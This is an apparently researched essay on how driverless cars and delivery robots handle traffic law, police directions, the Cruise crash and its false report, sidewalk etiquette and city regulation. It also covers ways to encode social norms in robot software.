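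"Assertive" also covers two different kinds of behaviour. A car that pulls away promptly when its turn comes is easier to read, as Brown and Pelikan recommend, and helps everyone at the intersection. Creeping towards someone still on the crosswalk saves the passenger a second or two and makes the pedestrian less sure that she is safe. Waymo has a good case for pulling away promptly, but its argument about disruption hardly supports creeping towards pedestrians.

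The change was also hard on people who had learned the old behaviour. A pedestrian who has encountered a hundred very cautious Waymos will reasonably expect the next one to wait, and some people may even take advantage of that. A software update can make her expectation wrong overnight, whereas human drivers in a city become more aggressive gradually. A company that plans to make its cars less likely to wait should tell the public first.

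### Should a car follow the law or the custom?

Ludwick gave Bindley an example of a rule that Waymo's cars sometimes break. A delivery truck has stopped in the road, and the only way past it is across a double yellow line. Drivers aren't supposed to cross the line, but they aren't supposed to obstruct traffic either. A human would go round the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too.

Another example is speed. If most drivers on a freeway go 75 mph where the limit is 65, a car that keeps to the limit obeys the law but doesn't do what the drivers around it expect. In tests, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software often sped, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*.

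One reason for a driverless car to imitate good human drivers is that other people plan around what drivers usually do, which isn't always what the law requires, and a car that does something else surprises them. Another is that rules conflict, as they do for a car behind the truck, and nobody can write down every exception in advance. Kuipers makes a similar point about moral rules, and thinks this is why people also learn from examples of good conduct. On this view, the best guide for a car behind the truck is what a considerate and experienced driver would do.

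One argument for strict legality is that the public can read the law and vote for people who will change it. A company that trains its cars on custom chooses privately which customs to copy, and has an interest in those that save time. It also has to decide which drivers are good. One of the people Bindley interviewed admitted that she rolls through stop signs, but only when it is safe, and she didn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge that. Her doubt is reasonable, because making such exceptions is safe only if the car can reliably tell when they are safe.

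Scale makes this argument stronger, because one driver who stops illegally to let out a friend harms hardly anyone, but a fleet can park illegally thousands of times a year. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, reports that Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 by mid-July 2026. Some of this increase must come from fleet growth. The most common offence was parking in spaces reserved for particular vehicles, such as tour buses. The fines since the start of 2025 came to $957,008, or about $115 each. Waymo pays them and says it is working to improve, but at that price a company could easily treat illegal parking as a business expense.

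The truck and the freeway call for different answers, although the usual practice breaks a rule in both cases. Behind the truck, obeying the line would leave everyone stuck until its driver returned. The line protects oncoming traffic, and the car can check that nothing is coming before it crosses for a few seconds. A car that can't see far enough past the truck should wait.

On the freeway, a car can usually keep to the limit in the right-hand lane without blocking anyone, and speeding would put people at greater risk for the whole trip. On the assumptions used earlier for the Santa Monica crash, a car going 65 mph stops in about 66 metres, while one going 75 mph needs about 87. Where the slower car would have stopped, the faster one would still be going 38 mph. Driving at 75 mph instead of 65 would save the passenger a little over a minute on a ten-mile stretch.

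The best argument for keeping pace with speeding traffic is that a slower car forces others to brake or change lanes around it. This is somewhat persuasive where traffic is merging, and it might justify briefly exceeding the limit there. But a large fleet helps set the pace it matches. Maxwell reports that Waymo plans to grow from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months. If all those cars kept to the limit, traffic on some roads might well slow down.

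So it is better for a driverless car to obey the law by default, with a few exceptions that the company publishes and regulators can check. An exception is easiest to defend when obeying the rule would block other people and briefly breaking it would not endanger anyone the rule protects. Engineers can formally rank the rules for such cases, but someone still has to decide which rules rank higher.

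Most of the violations on record are easy to judge. Passing a stopped school bus, for example, is illegal, and no good driver would do it. Austin's school district wrote in November 2025 that Waymo cars had done so 19 times that school year, according to The Austin Chronicle. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo updated its software, but the violations continued, and the district has issued at least 25 citations.

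### Emergencies and police directions

In an emergency, the usual rules can change within minutes, and people often have only their voices, hands and vehicles to communicate the changes. At about two in the morning on 1 March 2026, a gunman attacked people near a bar in downtown Austin. Four people died, including the gunman, and 15 others were injured. A few minutes after the first emergency call, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance. The car was picking up a passenger, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). The ambulance took another route, and city officials said the delay didn't affect patient care or the overall response.

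The cars that failed to respond to hand signals were at a nearby intersection, where firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances. The firefighters waved through several cycles of the traffic light. City staff expected Waymo to use a geofence, an electronic boundary that cars may not enter, to keep its cars about 1,000 feet from a major emergency. An ambulance commander said the area Waymo closed off was much smaller.

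Austin police noticed in July 2023 that driverless cars obey traffic signals more reliably than they obey officers, a lieutenant told the city council. The city has logged 248 incidents involving driverless cars since 2023, though this number includes collisions and near misses, and officials haven't independently verified the reports.

An officer's signals are hard for software to read because the officer may be standing anywhere, half lit and waving a torch, whereas a traffic light has a known position and three colours. The car also has to work out who is entitled to direct it, since a car that obeyed everyone in a bright jacket would be easy to misdirect. The family at the kerb who waved a car on were only making an offer, but an officer's wave is an order that overrides a green light. A human driver who couldn't understand an officer's signals could open the window and ask, but the Austin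 responders had to stop what they were doing and contact a company.

In July 2026, the federal regulator told developers of driverless cars that it had found "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Its letter gives no rate, so we can't tell from it whether driverless cars obstruct emergencies more often than human drivers do. But the agency points out that human drivers who do it face fines and even jail.

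On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, near San Francisco, using patrol cars to hold back the vehicles behind them so that workers could clear debris from the road ahead. A driverless Waymo tried to get past. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes video of the car edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitating, until an officer swerved into the gap. Jalopnik describes the car in the video as trying to speed past in the left lane. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, the highway patrol confirmed that several officers had used their vehicles to block the Waymo, and said that it then stayed behind them. The officers had no contact with Waymo about the incident.

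A traffic break illustrates what Brown and his colleagues mean by communication through movement. Drivers understand that they must stay behind the patrol cars partly from the lights and partly from the way the cars slow down and hold the lanes. Software that misses this signal can treat the empty road ahead as a chance to overtake. Waymo's efforts to make its cars more assertive may have contributed, but no investigation has established that.

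Five days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, the department cited the traffic break and an incident in which three Waymos entered a restricted construction zone. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in all its US markets. It had already paused freeway trips in May because of construction zones, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the trips in July. California had introduced rules in July that let officers report a car's violations and order fleets out of an emergency area.

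### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. On the evening of 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked but ran her over before stopping.

If the Cruise car had stayed where it was, the story would mostly have been about the Nissan. But the Cruise car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it followed its procedure to pull over instead of making an emergency stop, as it would have after a frontal collision. It also didn't detect that the woman was underneath, and it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A mapping error contributed to the decision to pull over, which was unnecessary because the car was already in the outermost lane. Cruise published these findings from an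 engineering firm it had hired.

Pulling over after a minor bump is good practice, since it clears the road. But a human driver who had just run over a pedestrian would know the person must be near the wheels, and would get out and look before moving the car. A driverless car that can't detect what is underneath it should stay still after hitting a person until somebody has checked.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Staff met that day with officials from the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV, among others. They planned to play a 45-second video that showed the whole incident and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. When the video played properly for the city's police, fire and transport officials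 that afternoon, they noticed the dragging and asked about it.

Cruise also had to send NHTSA a written account of what happened before, during and after the crash. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the report left out the dragging. Cruise gave the agency the full video the same day, but it didn't correct the report then or in a second report ten days after the crash. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise showed the media an incomplete video because it was so intent on blaming the human driver.

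The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence didn't establish that anyone had meant to mislead them. Federal prosecutors took a harsher view of Cruise's written report, and in November 2024 the company admitted to a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. The firm's conclusion and the charge don't strictly contradict each other, because the firm assessed the intentions of particular people, mainly in the briefings, while the charge was against the company. But judging by Cruise's admission, the firm's conclusions alone gave too favourable a picture of the company.

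The penalties came from several authorities:

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **California DMV** | October 2023 | Suspension of Cruise's permits for driverless cars |
| **NHTSA** | September 2024 | A $1.5 million fine for not fully reporting the crash |
| **Federal prosecutors** | November 2024 | A $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement under which they can still prosecute if Cruise breaks its terms |

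Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports the NHTSA fine. The agreement with prosecutors also required a safety compliance programme and annual reports. Cruise's chief executive left, as did nine other people whose departures the company linked to its response to the crash.

The car had recorded the whole event accurately, and the company had the video within hours. The duty to tell the truth about it belonged entirely to people, as the tool view holds, and even a perfectly designed car could not have carried it out for them. The $2 million in fines was small for a company backed by General Motors, but the suspension took Cruise's driverless cars off the road, which is the penalty Kuipers had in mind for robots that don't meet their responsibilities. One of the DMV's stated reasons for the suspension was that Cruise hadn't told it about the dragging.

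## Who should give way on the sidewalk?

A driverless car that blocks a lane or ignores an officer has usually broken a written rule, but few written rules cover sidewalks. *ACME* (2026), which introduces a dataset for robots that move among people, points out that roads have lane markings, traffic lights and right-of-way laws. Pedestrians rely instead on unwritten customs about how much distance to keep, which side to walk on, and who yields in a tight space.

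Customs for giving way on the sidewalk mostly assume that both people can see each other and that either can step aside. But anyone may use a sidewalk, without having to pass a test as drivers do. A small child may suddenly run back the way she came, a blind man may not know that a robot has stopped in front of him, and a wheelchair user can't step off the curb to get around it.

### Measuring unwritten rules

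Robotics researchers call moving politely among people "social navigation". They have studied personal distance more than any other norm. The anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into an intimate zone (closer than 0.45 metres), a personal zone (up to 1.2 metres), a social zone (up to 3.6 metres) and a public zone beyond that. Researchers track a robot and the people near it, then calculate the share of time the robot spent in each zone.

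A robot on a sidewalk often can't avoid entering a pedestrian's personal zone. Suppose the sidewalk is 2 metres wide, the robot is 0.55 metres wide and the pedestrian's shoulders are 0.5 metres wide. Even if they keep to opposite edges, they will pass with only 0.95 metres between them.

Another norm is to pass on the usual side, and researchers count how often people and robots do so. In a hallway experiment, *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) found that 69% of encounters ended with a pass on the same side. One version of the robot picked a side at random and signalled it early. It followed the convention only about half the time but still coordinated better with people than versions that gave no such signal, so a clear early signal apparently matters more than keeping to the usual side.

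People also avoid walking through groups. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026) tests whether a robot does the same by marking a zone around people who are talking or queuing and timing how long the robot spends inside it. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) describes a cleaning robot at a European airport that would have done badly on this test. It headed for a gap between two people in a café queue. They moved apart to let it through, but it stopped, wiggled, and eventually went round the queue, which forced a third person to move too.

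One could measure blocked ramps and doors in the same way, by timing how long a robot stands in a marked area. But keeping that area clear may matter only some of the time. Another of the airport robots was sweeping in front of a closed gate, in nobody's way, when a plane arrived and its passengers came out. The robot got stuck in the crowd, and a supervisor had to drive it away.

*Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) deals directly with who gives way by estimating how much each party did to avoid a conflict. In one example, a robot overtakes a woman who can't see it behind her and gets 100% of the credit for avoiding a collision. Its score falls to 64% if the measure also counts her personal space, because the robot passed too close.

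### A laboratory test and a simulated city

Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026), in *RESONATE*, tested eight navigation programs on a real robot in Turin. Each program attempted eight situations, such as passing someone in a hallway or turning into a narrow passage as someone came out, five times each, for a total of 320 runs. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 278 runs. It hit a person in 7, hit another obstacle in 8, and ran out of time in 24. The navigation software failed in the other 3.

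The seven collisions happened even though the conditions were easy. The robot moved at no more than 0.6 metres per second, a slow walking pace. The 30 participants were all between 20 and 40, and they wore markers that let cameras track their positions almost to the millimetre. A robot on a street has to detect people of all ages, including toddlers, with its own sensors.

Distance was a poor guide to what people liked. In the narrow turn, the program that stayed furthest from people had an average closest distance of 0.83 metres, but it finished only one run in five and got the lowest rating, 2.4 out of 5. Another program had an average closest distance of 0.52 metres, finished every run and scored 3.8. With so few runs this is only a hint, but it makes sense, since a robot that freezes in a passage gets in everyone's way.

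*SidewalkBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested nine navigation models on simulated city sidewalks. On long routes, even the best model hit something, left the sidewalk or froze about once every 150 metres. Nearly all the models struggled with complex pedestrian behaviour and with gestures. They steered by camera alone, whereas commercial robots usually have other sensors and remote staff, so we can't infer from this how often real deliveries go wrong. But three of the researchers are affiliated with Coco Robotics, a delivery-robot company that had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

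### Who gives way in practice

On real streets, people give way more often than robots do. In *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) followed Starship Technologies' knee-high robots through the English towns of Milton Keynes and Northampton. A window cleaner stopped work and cleared a space for one. The robot slowed down where a person would probably have hurried through, and the cleaner told it to hurry up and nudged it with a foot. A restaurant worker pulled back a trolley and waited for a robot to pass before placing a traffic cone by an open basement door. One pedestrian squeezed between a robot and a lamppost, and another almost tripped when the robot ahead braked for no visible reason.

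For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week in each of two Seoul districts and found that people consistently made way for delivery robots, which rarely moved aside first. The robots sounded a horn or played a polite recording asking to pass, but only for people, not for banners, boxes, dogs or other delivery robots.

Asking only those who can understand the request is reasonable, and human couriers say "excuse me" too. But a courier also steps aside when that is easier. Many people in the busier district were hurrying with phones in their hands and didn't look down, so they noticed the robot only at the last moment.

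Cheon and Shin call their findings partial, and neither study counted how often each side gave way. Most of these adjustments are tiny. People who worked on the Seoul streets all day weren't bothered by the robots, but office workers heading to lunch often found them a nuisance.

### Is helping a robot unpaid work?

Some people help the robots as well as stepping aside for them. In one of the English towns, a passer-by stopped to press the crossing button for a robot. In Tallinn, Estonia, people have freed robots from snow. Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn* reports that police officers stopped traffic for one that had been "looking around with a sad face".

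This help is cooperation in Kuipers's sense only if both sides share a purpose or benefit. The operators say that their robots reduce traffic and emissions, which would benefit pedestrians too. But a pedestrian gets that benefit whether or not she helps, while her help saves the company the cost of sending somebody. Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti (2025) conclude in *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration* that such encounters look much more like people accommodating robots than like collaboration between equals.

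People often do small favours for strangers, such as holding a door, and don't call it unpaid work. This is partly because the favours tend to even out. The courier you hold a door for today may hold one for you tomorrow, but the robots in these studies had little to offer in return.

Freeing a robot from the snow is still a favor, since anyone can walk past, and most people probably do. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of the researchers' own robot, recorded passers-by helping it 29 times in 15.5 hours. That is about once for every 450 people who passed, based on the study's reported foot traffic, though many of them may have passed when it didn't need help.

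Help from passers-by becomes less like a gift and more like unpaid work if a company counts on it and hires fewer people to rescue its robots. Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss (2022), in *With a Little Help of Humans*, studied robots stuck in Tallinn's snow. They thought human help was a reasonable way around such problems, but raised ethical concerns about commercial technology that relies on passers-by to work.

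Stepping aside is less voluntary, because the alternative is often a collision or a stand-off. West Hollywood, California, at least charges the companies for using its sidewalks. According to Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, operators there pay annual fees, penalties for breaking disability-access rules or entering forbidden areas, and $4 per robot per day from advertising. The money goes towards making the city more accessible. If a robot makes 400 people step aside in a day, the advertising payment comes to one cent per person. That may be a fair price for a second of an office worker's time, but it doesn't help someone who can't step aside.

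### The dispute in Chicago

Chicago's pilot programme formally began in 2022, under Mayor Lori Lightfoot, but most residents did not encounter any robots for years. CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* reports that the city licensed Coco in November 2024 and that its competitor Serve Robotics started in September 2025. The pilot runs until May 2027 unless the City Council ends it sooner or extends it.

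Late in 2025, many more robots appeared, and a resident, Josh Robertson, started a petition to suspend the programme. According to MyJoyOnline, he had rather liked the first robot he saw, but changed his mind on a walk with his family, when they had to dodge one on "the one strip reserved for walking". His petition asks the city to stop the robots until it has tested their safety and set clear rules.

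Early in 2026, Daniel La Spata, who represents the 1st Ward on the council, surveyed residents online about letting the companies expand there. Futurism reported that nearly 83% of the roughly 500 respondents strongly disagreed with expansion. La Spata had already temporarily barred Serve from the ward. He then refused to let Coco expand, though it kept the area it already served.

In late March, a Serve robot crashed into a glass bus shelter in the West Town neighbourhood, and a Coco robot hit another in Old Town. IBTimes Singapore reported that both companies accepted responsibility, paid for the repairs and described such accidents as rare. It also reported that the city had published no figures on complaints or collisions, so nobody can check how rare the accidents are.

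By mid-year, robots could no longer operate in two small areas of Chicago. At the end of August, a runner filmed a cluster of Coco robots blocking a sidewalk. Coco blamed a "deployment error" that made several robots change route at once as they left their station. ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reported that the company apologised and said being a good neighbour mattered to it.

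By October, the petition had more than 4,600 signatures. That month, two customers sued Coco and Serve, claiming the robots had scanned their faces and hands without consent. Both companies deny the claim.

These numbers show that opposition exists but not how widespread it is. People who care strongly are the most likely to answer a ward survey, and 4,600 signatures is less than 0.2% of Chicago's population. Santa Monica, California, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots, seems to have had much less opposition. The official who runs the city's programme told Next City that complaints are infrequent, and that someone occasionally reports a robot treating them "brusquely".

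But complaints are a weak measure too, because hardly anyone would call the city after squeezing past a lamppost. The two cities also differ in how many companies operate and where. To compare them properly, we would need to know how often people have to stop, turn back or step into the road for each mile the robots travel.

### Other bans and the companies' replies

Toronto has kept robots off its sidewalks since 2021, and San Francisco confines them to less busy areas. The council in Glendale, California, was considering a temporary ban in mid-2026. Ardy Kassakhian, a council member, said he had seen a stand-off between a robot and an elderly person. He also said that no company had asked the city for permission, and that the council didn't know at first whose robots they were.

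In October 2026, the British campaign group Living Streets called for a ban on delivery robots on sidewalks across the UK. Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026) reports that the group cited a YouGov poll in which 60% of people said the robots shouldn't be on sidewalks, without giving the poll's sample size or dates. Living Streets says the government hasn't approved the current trials. The government says the robots operate in partnership with local authorities and that a new bill will allow formal trials. It has promised to consult the public before making any permanent rules.

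The companies mostly reply that people get used to the robots. Starship calls its machines friendly and polite, although some people in Sheffield have reportedly vandalised the ones that deliver for Uber Eats. Miki Kuusi, the chief executive of the delivery company Deliveroo, says it is easy to come up with fears on paper, but the robots blend in once they are on the streets. The Seoul study partly supports this, since robots that had been running there for more than a year attracted little attention. But people also get used to things that inconvenience them, and Pelikan and colleagues likewise write that accommodating the robots doesn't imply accepting them.

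A stronger reply is that the robots could help some of the people critics worry about. A disability advocate in San José told reporters she feared for people with wheelchairs and walkers, but said robots might also bring groceries to residents who have trouble getting out. Robots and wheelchairs also need the same ramps. In the Venice area of Los Angeles, Coco worked out where three new kerb ramps would open up several blocks to both, and the city built them.

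### Pedestrian status or a duty to yield?

In several US states, South Korea and Japan, the law treats delivery robots much like pedestrians. South Korea first exempted them from its road traffic regulations in July 2023, and later changed its law to treat certified robots as pedestrians. A robot with this status may use the crosswalk but has to wait for the signal, and drivers must stop for it.

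Giving robots the same legal status as pedestrians doesn't decide who gives way on the sidewalk, because the law rarely ranks one pedestrian above another. If a robot meets a man with a walking frame on a narrow stretch, there is usually no legal rule for which of them should move. Experience in Milton Keynes and Seoul suggests it will usually be the man.

Other laws require robots to yield to everyone, and a law can combine the two approaches. Florida gives a "personal delivery device" the rights and duties of a pedestrian, but requires it to yield to pedestrians on sidewalks and crosswalks. Japan requires delivery robots to make way for people on foot, and limits them to 6 kilometres per hour.

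Requiring robots to yield is the better rule. When a robot waits, the only loss is time, and it falls on the company that sent the robot, whereas a person who swerves may fall or end up in the road. The duty would slow deliveries at busy times. In Seoul, the robots kept stopping and honking at lunchtime but ran smoothly outside peak hours, so an operator there could send fewer of them at noon.

The law also has to define yielding. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) gives a robot a "yielding score", the percentage of the time it stops, or nearly stops, when somebody is in a zone in front of it. A robot that stops in the middle of a narrow sidewalk would score 100% even if it blocked a wheelchair user behind it, much as in the earlier kerb ramp example. So yielding should mean leaving enough room to pass, and backing up if there isn't enough.

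David Rodriguez, a co-founder of the delivery company Robot.com, goes further and says robots should stay off sidewalks that are too narrow for them to pass a wheelchair. But he declined to give a minimum width, and a city can't enforce the rule without one.

### Who may let robots in?

Even a robot that always gave way would be using public space for business, and somebody has to decide whether to allow that. In Glendale, the companies in effect decided for themselves. In San José, transport officials have let Coco and Serve operate under informal understandings while the city writes its permit and insurance rules, according to the Chinese-language World Journal's *法規研議中 聖荷西擬允許送貨機器人上路 引發公共安全爭議*. Chicago's council approved its pilot before people had any experience of the robots, and the strongest objections have since come from particular neighbourhoods.

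Whether robots may use the sidewalk can't be up to each pedestrian. If everyone had a veto, nothing new could ever be allowed there, and nobody asks permission to jog or push a pram. But joggers and parents have their own claim to the sidewalk as members of the public, while a delivery robot has no such claim and is there on behalf of a company and its customers. Cities commonly require a café to get a permit before it puts tables on the sidewalk, however tidy the tables are, and a robot company should need one for the same reason.

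The customer's consent can't replace the pedestrian's, because the pedestrian is the one who has to move. Whether customers consent is also in dispute. A Serve executive defended the robots as "an option for the consumer" and "not a mandate". But Antena 3's *Roboții livratori sunt acuzați că scanează fețele clienților*, citing the Associated Press, reports that both men who sued in Chicago say they never chose robot delivery.

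Even well-behaved robots therefore need permission from a body that the people on the sidewalk can vote out. That body should decide after a trial, using figures it has collected itself. Chicago was right at least to have its pilot end in 2027 unless the council acts, because the companies then have to win the city's approval again.

Robots that are allowed on the sidewalk still have to behave well there. Most voters can step off the kerb to get around a robot, and they may think a cheap takeaway is worth the trouble. They can vote to allow robots on the sidewalk, but they can't give up a wheelchair user's claim to get past.

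## How can a robot be made to know and apply social norms?

Before a delivery robot can respect a wheelchair user's claim to get past, its engineers have to express that claim in a form software can use. Kuipers explains that this is difficult partly because a robot on the street often has to decide immediately, in endlessly varied situations. He compares the boundary between right and wrong conduct to the edge of a fractal, which has so much fine detail that a simple curve can only approximate it. A robot also has to be able to explain its actions, because people correct each other partly by asking for explanations. Norms also differ between places, so a car that follows Boston's norms would drive on the wrong side of the road in Singapore.

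*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 48 machines whose designers tried to make them sensitive to ethics. Some follow rules that people wrote, some learn from examples, and some do both.

### Traffic law as logic

The most direct method is to write norms down as formulas. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, did this for German traffic law on dual carriageways. They used linear temporal logic, which adds terms for time, such as "always", "next" and "until", to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if". Each rule has the same form:

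□(premise → conclusion)

The box means "at every moment" and the arrow means "if … then". German law forbids drivers to speed up while someone is overtaking them. The formula for this rule is "at every moment, if the car is to the right of another car and near it, it does not accelerate", which a program can check many times a second. Exceptions go into the "if" part. For example, the rule against passing on the right doesn't apply in dense traffic or in a lane for joining the road.

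Programmers have to give every word in a rule an exact meaning in advance, whereas a court can decide what a vague word means after something has gone wrong. For the rule about being overtaken, the researchers took "near" to mean within 3 metres. The law gives no number for dense traffic, so they chose eight or more vehicles within 20 metres. They also found two rules that contradict each other. Traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers must let the merging cars in one at a time, and the law doesn't identify this as an exception.

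Esterle and colleagues then checked their formulas against recordings of real drivers in Germany and China. About one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. The recordings can't show whether those drivers broke the law or the formula is stricter than the law.

Language models could perhaps translate legal text into logic, but according to *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), their translations are often incorrect or incomplete unless somebody first simplifies the text. An incomplete formula is easy to miss because it looks as exact as a correct one.

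### Ranking the rules

A formula that is either true or false doesn't tell a car what to do when every option breaks some rule. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, presented a solution they used at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company. In a "rulebook", every option gets a score for how badly it breaks each rule, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit, the score might be the number of seconds spent above it, so that a car that has to speed does so only briefly. The rulebook also ranks the rules. To compare two options, the car finds the highest-ranked rule on which their scores differ and takes the option with the lower score.

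Suppose a car is behind a stopped truck, and three rules tell it not to stay blocked, to leave at least a metre of clearance from everything, and not to cross the line in the middle of the road. It has three options:

| Option | Stays blocked | Clearance missing | Time over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 1 (yes) | 0 m | 0 s |
| **Squeeze past inside the lane** | 0 (no) | 0.6 m | 0 s |
| **Cross the line** | 0 (no) | 0 m | 4 s |

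If the engineers rank the rules in the order of the columns, the first rule eliminates waiting and the second eliminates squeezing past, so the car crosses the line. If they rank not crossing the line above keeping clearance, the car squeezes past, 40 centimetres from the truck. Censi and colleagues got the same two results when their software planned a path around a stationary vehicle.

Now suppose a cyclist is coming the other way, and crossing the line would leave her only 20 centimetres, 0.8 metres less than the required clearance. If the rules are ranked in the order of the columns, the car still does not wait, and it squeezes past the truck, whose driver may be about to open the door. If clearance ranks first, not staying blocked second and the line third, the car waits for the cyclist to pass and then crosses. Both rankings produce the same behaviour on an empty road, so engineers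 who tested only there would not discover that the first ranking is dangerous.

A strict ranking can also be too rigid. If clearance ranks highest, a car that could pass the truck with 99 centimetres to spare would wait behind it indefinitely because it was one centimetre short of the required metre. Engineers can avoid this by giving two rules the same rank and adding their scores, but then they have to decide how many seconds of delay a centimetre of clearance is worth.

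The ranking can also favour the company over the public. In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 21 mph, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake and made the impact gentler. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above avoiding those that others caused, it stayed in its lane and the impact was harder. The second ranking is defensible, since the driver in the opposite lane had done nothing wrong, but a company that wanted only to avoid liability would choose it too.

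A rulebook at least makes such choices visible. Censi and colleagues think that national or global regulations, not engineers, should settle the choices about safety and liability after public discussion. They also propose a base rulebook of rules that hold everywhere, to which each region adds its own. Their cars used about 15 rules, and they estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

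Even within one city, no single ranking of the rules suits every situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a test for driving software, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which making progress may rank above keeping to its side of the road. Other researchers attach layers of exceptions to each rule. According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a program can then work out whether an exception justified a violation, which would help a car explain its actions.

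A rulebook still has no penalty for a harm that no rule covers. The delivery robot that stopped on a kerb ramp and trapped a woman in the road was obeying its rule to keep still near people, but it had no rule about ramps.

### Learning from stored cases

Kuipers proposes giving a robot a memory of examples as well as rules. He writes each example, or case, as ⟨S, A, S′, v⟩. S is a situation, A is the action the robot took, S′ is the situation that resulted, and v is an evaluation of the whole episode, such as good or bad. The robot's memory might include these two:

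| S | A | S′ | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a ramp, wheelchair user approaching | Stay still | She is stuck in the road | Bad |
| Robot near a ramp, wheelchair user approaching | Wait beside the ramp | She gets onto the sidewalk | Good |

At the next corner, the robot retrieves the cases most like what it sees, adapts the good action, and avoids the bad one. Kuipers expects this to be quick enough for urgent decisions. Afterwards, when there is time, the robot evaluates what happened and stores it as a new case. Much more slowly, it groups similar cases and extracts a rule, such as not stopping where somebody needs to get through. That rule could apply to a doorway or a gap in a fence that the robot had never encountered.

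The design combines three ethical theories that philosophers usually treat as rivals. Learning from examples comes from virtue ethics, judging results comes from utilitarianism, and the extracted rules resemble the duties of deontology. The design is only a sketch, though, and Kuipers leaves open whether comparing the situations before and after an action can adequately describe moral conduct.

Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, worked through a small example. Somebody in a kitchen asks a robot for something to cut a tomato, and it picks up a knife. Before approaching her, it compares its plan with three stored scenarios:

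| Stored scenario | Similarity to the plan | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attacks a person from behind with a baseball bat | 0.4465 | No |
| Someone surprises a person from behind with flowers | 0.4285 | Yes |
| Someone carries a hot saucepan behind people and warns them | 0.2910 | Yes |

The plan most resembles the attack, so the robot changes the plan to speak before moving towards her. The new plan most resembles the saucepan scenario, so the robot goes ahead.

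A considerate cook would do the same, but the robot nearly got it wrong. The attack case scored only 0.018 higher for similarity than the flowers case. If the description of the kitchen had been slightly different, the flowers case might have scored higher, and the robot would have walked up behind her silently with a knife. Stored cases typically have this weakness. They work only if the program measures similarity by what matters morally, so the original problem of deciding what matters remains.

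### Recognising which norm applies

In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle speculates that people know more norms than words. People rarely search through all these norms, because cues in their surroundings, such as a place, an object or a person's role, activate the ones that apply. Someone who enters a library, for example, lowers her voice without first considering the norms for other places.

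Malle and the roboticist Matthias Scheutz call the broader ability moral competence. Sarathy and colleagues, who include Scheutz, describe norms as working in several parts of the mind. In perception, norms help a person notice that a situation is morally charged or that somebody has broken a norm. In decisions, they limit what she will do. In communication, they let her criticise others, apologise, or justify breaking a norm. A robot that used norms only to limit its decisions might behave well most of the time but be unable to apologise or justify itself when it didn't.

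The same researchers make rules depend on context by attaching a setting and a degree of confidence to each one. One rule, with a confidence of at least 0.8, is that an object with a sharp edge in a kitchen is something to cut with. If the robot is 95% sure that the object has a sharp edge, its confidence in the conclusion is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Other rules favour holding a knife by the blade when handing it over, unless the blade is dirty.

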